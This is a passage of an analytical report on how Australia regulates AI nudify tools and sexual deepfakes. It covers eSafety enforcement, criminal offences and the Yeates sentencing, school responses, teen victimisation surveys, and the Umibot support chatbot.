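The best Australian evidence comes from enforcement under the older rules. The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reported that after eSafety acted, eight of the most widely used nudify services had withdrawn from Australia or introduced age restrictions and stricter standards. So at least some operators respond to a regulator, even without a complete ban.

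A service that withdraws from Australia becomes harder for everyone there to use, whereas one that checks ages may keep out a 14-year-old but still let a 40-year-old man upload a photo of his colleague. Age checks therefore do little to protect the adults in Henry's surveys.

Complaints to eSafety about digitally altered intimate images rose from 52 in 2024–25 to 139 in 2025–26, according to Delaney, even though eSafety had taken its enforcement action in 2025. This doesn't prove that the action failed, because the numbers are small, more victims may have learned where to complain, and the total might have been higher without enforcement. Worldwide traffic figures don't show whether the action worked either, because they don't isolate the effect of one country's restrictions.

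A better test would track Australian visits to the affected services, their competitors and copies of the same sites before and after the services withdrew. Blocking achieved little if most users moved elsewhere, but a fall in total use would show that the inconvenience put some people off. Such a fall is plausible, given how many perpetrators describe what they did as a joke or an experiment. Some people will use VPNs and private channels to get around a ban, as Henry says, but it can still prevent a lot of abuse.

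### Censorship and general-purpose AI

The main political objection to the Act concerns free speech. The opposition argued in the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft gave politicians sweeping powers over lawful speech, news and political debate. The US ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the Act if his party wins the 2028 election, when the duty of care would have been in force for about a year at most.

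iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports the regulator's answer that internet companies rely on engagement to make money. The implication is presumably that they have a commercial reason not to remove too much. That is reassuring about popular political posts, but less so about sex education or consensual adult images, which a cautious company might give up to avoid a fine.

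The objection is much weaker against the nudify notices, because they apply to tools rather than opinions and a tribunal can review them. The notices could still restrict some lawful use, since an adult may agree to have their picture altered. But the tools rarely check whether the person in the photo has agreed, so it is difficult to protect that use without also permitting the abuse.

Drawing the line between a nudify tool and a general image generator is harder. The "predominant" test keeps general tools from being removed because of a minority of users, but it can miss the larger source of harm. Suppose a nudify site makes 100,000 images a month, all of them fake nudes, while a general image editor makes 50 million, of which 1% are fake nudes. The editor makes five times as many fake nudes as the site, but only the site meets the test.

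The duty of care is supposed to cover that gap because it applies to AI chatbots as well as to apps and games. A company with a general product will have to reduce the risk of this abuse but will not have to withdraw the product. Until the duty begins, Australia can act quickly against websites built to undress people, but must rely on older rules for general chatbots that can do the same thing.

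## Her views on criminal offences, school incidents and support for victims

Criminal law deals with the people who use nudify tools, not the companies that supply them. Henry and her co-authors think criminal laws help set norms, but doubt that they prevent much abuse on their own. She therefore also wants better education, particularly for young people, and more support for victims.

### What Australian law covers

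The law is strictest when the person depicted is under 18. In her September 2025 article, Henry explained that it is a crime to create, possess, access, ask for or share child sexual abuse material, even if AI generated it. A 16-year-old boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate can therefore face charges even if he shows it to nobody, and so can a friend who asks him for a copy.

Sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes of adults was already a crime in most of Australia. Henry counted only Victoria and New South Wales as states where making one was a crime, and the New South Wales offence was not yet in force. New South Wales' *Commencement Proclamation* (2025) set its start date as 16 February 2026. South Australia's law against making them took effect earlier, on 3 November 2025.

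Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, gives the maximum sentences:

| Law on images of adults | In force | Is making one a crime by itself? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 2024 | No | Six years for sharing, seven if the sharer also made it |
| Victoria | By June 2024 | Yes | Three years |
| South Australia | November 2025 | Yes | Two years, or one for threats |
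| New South Wales | February 2026 | Yes | Three years |

The South Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Nation leading changes tackling the dark side of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the state's maximum penalty as four years. The higher figure probably applies to images of children, since a speaker in the Parliament of South Australia (*Legislative Council*, 2025) said the penalty would be higher if the person depicted was under 17.

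Queensland may be the next to legislate. Cedar News' *New Queensland laws ironing out a legal loophole on pornographic 'deepfakes'* (2026) reported in October on proposed maximum sentences of three years for adult offenders and 18 months for children.

### The Yeates case

The federal offence covers creation only indirectly. Prosecutors have to prove that someone transmitted sexual material of an adult without consent. If that person also made or altered the material, the offence is aggravated and the maximum sentence rises from six years to seven.

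William Yeates, a law student from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under this law. When he was 18, he took photos from a teenager's social media account, used AI to turn them into sexual images and videos, and posted these on X and another site with offensive captions. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) reports that he committed the offences between October 2024 and February 2025, and that the prosecutor asked for "some actual custody" to deter others.

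On 27 October 2026, Judge Anne Barnett sentenced Yeates to two years and three months in prison but suspended the term on condition that he enter a three-year good behaviour bond. According to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026), she called the offending particularly serious because the material could reach a very large audience and stay online indefinitely. She also took into account his youth, guilty plea, remorse, mental health diagnoses and lack of earlier offences. The sentence also covered charges of harassment and publishing personal data. Yeates must pay the victim's medical expenses.

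The victim told the court that the images were fake but their impact was "painfully real". She still needs psychological support and fears that the images will resurface.

If Yeates had made the same images and kept them on his laptop, the federal offence would not have applied. Mondaq's *AI sexual deepfake images and audio laws offences and penalties* identifies this as a gap that the New South Wales law fills.

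Other offenders have gone to prison, including a Brisbane man who made fake nudes of women and girls (Information Age, *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images*, 2026). Two cases with different victims and charges aren't enough to predict a typical sentence.

### Do these laws deter people?

Umbach and colleagues took the high victim rates in Australia and South Korea as a sign that laws don't do enough to deter the abuse. South Korea's law is particularly strict, since people there can be imprisoned for up to three years just for viewing non-consensual intimate images.

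This inference is weak because a single survey has no before-and-after comparison. Some of the abuse that respondents reported may have happened before the relevant law existed. Countries with a serious problem may also be more likely to pass laws, which would produce high rates alongside strict laws even if the laws worked. The survey took place in 2023, so it provides no evidence about Australia's federal offence or the newer state ones.

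The paper's explanation of why laws might fail is more persuasive than its survey evidence. A law deters people only if they know about it and expect to face consequences. Most respondents knew little about deepfake pornography, so they probably knew even less about the laws against it. Victims may never discover an image, or may not want to report it, and prosecutions have been rare. If half of victims found out, a fifth of those went to the police, and the police identified the offender a third of the time, only about one offender in 30 would risk prosecution.

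Police also have limited time to trace anonymous accounts, and a company in another country may hold the records they need. Police may be unable to pursue an offender who lives abroad. Victims do much of the work themselves, and may have to find the images, show them to strangers and then wait. In the Yeates case, 20 months passed between the last offence and the sentence.

Australia's states have introduced their offences at different times, so researchers could now test deterrence properly there. They could ask people in New South Wales and Queensland what they had done in the past 12 months, repeat the survey after a year or two, and compare the changes. But to detect a fall in yearly offending from 1% of adults to 0.7%, even a simple before-and-after comparison in one state would need about 15,000 respondents each time, almost as many as took part in the 2023 survey across all ten countries.

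### Should making an image be a crime by itself?

The main argument for such an offence is that the wrong begins when someone makes a sexual image of another person without their consent. Secretly filming someone naked is wrong even if nobody else sees the film. Umbach and colleagues drew this analogy when they counted creating deepfakes as perpetration, though they acknowledged that others might disagree.

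The argument for a creation offence is also practical. If police find a folder of fake nudes of a man's colleagues, the offence lets them act before he posts any. It also helps when they can prove who made an image but not who shared it.

In 2025, England and Wales made it a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. Bailie notes that offences based on consent don't require proof of the offender's motive. Saying it was only a joke is therefore no defence, which matters because many perpetrators in Henry's second survey said they were only joking.

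Full Stop Australia (2026), which runs support services for people affected by sexual violence, welcomed the New South Wales law and urged every state and territory to act.

One objection is that a private image resembles a sexual fantasy, which most people don't consider immoral, let alone criminal. Umbach and colleagues attribute this comparison to the scholar Öhman, who called the problem the "pervert's dilemma". He answered that deepfakes look much worse against a background of gender inequality and violence against women. A simpler answer is that an image file, unlike a fantasy, can leak, and the person depicted bears that risk without having agreed to it.

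Enforcement is harder because police will rarely learn of an image that its maker keeps private unless they search his devices for another reason or somebody close to him finds it. Delaney interviewed a woman who discovered that her partner had been making sexual deepfakes of celebrities. Most makers will never be caught, so the offence may do more to help police in cases that have already come to light than to deter people from using nudify tools in private.

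A creation offence could also punish minor cases too harshly. Respondents to the second survey judged images made for personal use less harshly than images meant for distribution, but South Australia sets the same maximum sentence for making an image as for sharing it. Judges can give shorter sentences, but a lower maximum for images that stay private would reflect the difference more clearly and still let police act.

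### What a school can do: Bacchus Marsh Grammar

In June 2024, about 50 girls at Bacchus Marsh Grammar, a school in Victoria, found that someone had shared fake sexual images of them on Instagram and Snapchat. That week, Henry (2024), in *What to do if you or someone you know is targeted*, recommended five steps:

1. Report the images to the platform, the police and the eSafety Commissioner. If the person depicted is under 18, also report them to the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation, which the federal police lead.
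2. Get help from a friend, relative, teacher, counsellor or specialist service.
3. Create a hash of the image with Take It Down (for minors) or StopNCII (for adults). The tool computes the hash on the person's own device, so the image never leaves it, and sends only the hash to participating companies.
4. Block and report the perpetrator, if it is safe to do so.
5. Improve privacy settings and passwords.

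Reporting is the most useful step in a case like this because it brings in people with the power to act. Hashing is difficult because a girl needs a copy of the image, and many of the 50 may only have heard that one existed. Classmates who sent copies around to help would spread the images further. Better privacy settings may prevent another incident but can't undo this one, and they don't cover photos that a school or friend has posted. Henry stressed that victims are not to blame.

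The police, the regulator and the school can each do something the others can't. Police can investigate who made the images, seize devices and, because the girls are minors, pursue people who kept or requested copies.

eSafety doesn't need to wait for a criminal case. It can work with victims to get images taken down within 24 hours, and can issue warnings, removal orders and civil penalties to individuals as well as companies. Henry cautioned that copies may keep circulating after the first platform has removed an image.

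A school can act on the same day by separating the pupils involved, offering counselling, contacting parents and disciplining whoever was responsible, though it can't compel a platform to do anything. Henry gave the example of Salesian College in Melbourne, which had expelled a boy a week earlier for making sexual images of a teacher. Staff should probably record account names, links and times and leave any copying of the images to police, since possessing them may be an offence.

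Not every school responds well. One mother told Delaney that classmates had watched a fake video of a 14-year-old girl during a lesson. She said the teacher told the boys to put their phones away, the school did nothing more until police arrived, and it never punished the boys who had made the video. This is one parent's account, but it shows why a school needs a plan before an incident happens.

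### How many teenagers it affects

Henry's surveys did not include anyone under 18. The best Australian evidence on teenagers comes from Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*. They surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 from an online panel in March and April 2026, and weighted the results to match the population by age, sex and location.

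They asked whether anyone had shared sexual images of the respondent without consent, and whether an adult had asked the respondent online for sexual talk or images. Overall, 6.4% had experienced the first and 11.3% the second. Of those whose images someone had shared, 26% said AI was involved. Multiplying the two figures gives

6.4% × 26% ≈ 1.7%

of all respondents, or about 30 people. This isn't quite a rate of sexual deepfakes. The researchers' definition of AI involvement included fake voices and chatbots, which would make the figure too high. But they counted "don't know" as "no", and they didn't ask about images that nobody had shared, which would make it too low.

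AI abuse seems to affect boys and girls at broadly similar rates, despite the finding that it "disproportionately targeted boys". Among victims of image sharing, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved, but fewer boys were victims in the first place (5.0%, compared with 7.5% of girls). As a share of everyone surveyed, about 1.9% of boys and 1.5% of girls experienced image sharing involving AI, and with so few cases that difference could easily be due to chance. Girls seem to experience more online sexual abuse overall.

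Official complaints cover very few of these cases. eSafety received 139 complaints about altered images in 2025–26, covering people of all ages. If the 1.7% figure is roughly right, more than 15,000 Australians aged 16 to 18 would have experienced this at some point. Some will have gone to the police or a platform instead, but most of them probably made no official report.

Cubitt and colleagues found that 64.6% of victims had told someone. Of those, 65.7% had told friends, 43.3% parents and 13.2% an authority such as a teacher, doctor, police officer or helpline. Abuse also clustered among friends, and 39.7% of respondents with a friend who was a victim were victims themselves. A school that learns of one case should therefore look for others.

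### Education, bystanders and restorative justice

Henry wants schools to teach digital literacy and respectful relationships based on affirmative consent, which means that everyone involved actively agrees. Young people would learn how to recognise and negotiate consent when they request, receive or share an intimate image, including a deepfake. She opposes lessons that rely on shame and fear. A lesson that only warns girls not to post photos would do little to protect them from nudify tools, which can use an ordinary school portrait.

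In their 2024 paper, Umbach and colleagues put more emphasis on consequences. They recommend teaching people about the harm to victims and the possible penalties, with a focus on boys and men because they tend to regard the abuse as less serious. A teacher could do this without contradicting Henry by explaining the law plainly and spending most of the lesson on consent. But telling a class of 14-year-olds that they could face criminal charges is somewhat at odds with avoiding fear.

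Bystander training would teach people how to challenge harmful behaviour safely and support a victim. There is good reason to think it could help, because Asher Flynn, a criminologist at Monash University, told Delaney that peer approval and status were strikingly prominent in perpetrators' accounts, and that praise from others seemed to encourage some of them. If a boy makes a fake nude to impress his friends, he loses that reward if they disapprove. Friends are also who teenage victims most often tell.

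Henry's article cites no trials of either kind of teaching. Researchers could assign some schools to start the lessons a year before others and compare how many pupils in each group had made, shared or received a sexual deepfake. Asking only whether pupils disapproved of the abuse wouldn't be enough, because they can learn the right answer without changing their behaviour.

Henry also wants support services for perpetrators. Restorative justice would go further. With a trained facilitator's help, someone who admits causing harm hears from the victim and agrees on ways to repair it, such as deleting every copy of the image, naming everyone who received one and apologising. It could suit some school cases, where the pupils know each other and a victim may care more about stopping the images than about a conviction.

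A restorative process also carries risks. A school might favour it to avoid bad publicity, and a girl might feel pressure to forgive a popular classmate. In a case like Bacchus Marsh, 50 victims would want different things. It is also hard to tell whether an apology is sincere. Yeates read one to the court at a hearing where remorse could reduce his sentence. The process should therefore be voluntary for the victim, and agreeing to it shouldn't stop her from going to the police.

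### Umibot

Henry's team at RMIT built Umibot, a free and confidential chatbot for people who have experienced image-based abuse, including deepfakes. Users can get advice and information without first having to speak to a person. It also has information for bystanders and for perpetrators, who may be reluctant to phone a helpline.

The teenage survey suggests demand for a tool like Umibot. Of the victims who had told anyone, 18.7% had told an AI, slightly more than had told an authority. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small, roughly 35 and 25 people. Xinhua reported the figures as percentages of all victims, but the correct percentages on that basis would be about 12% and 9%. Cubitt and colleagues asked about AI in general, so their results don't show that teenagers use Umibot or find it helpful.

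A specialist chatbot like Umibot should be better than a general one at directing people to eSafety or a hashing tool. But its advice has to be correct for each user's age and state, and the law changed in South Australia and New South Wales within four months. It also can't remove an image or protect someone in danger.

Henry's 2024 article describes what Umibot offers but gives no results. A useful evaluation would check the chatbot's answers against current law and ask users a few weeks later whether they had reported the image, got it removed or spoken to someone. Comparing them with people given only a web page with the same information would show whether the chatbot helped more than the page.
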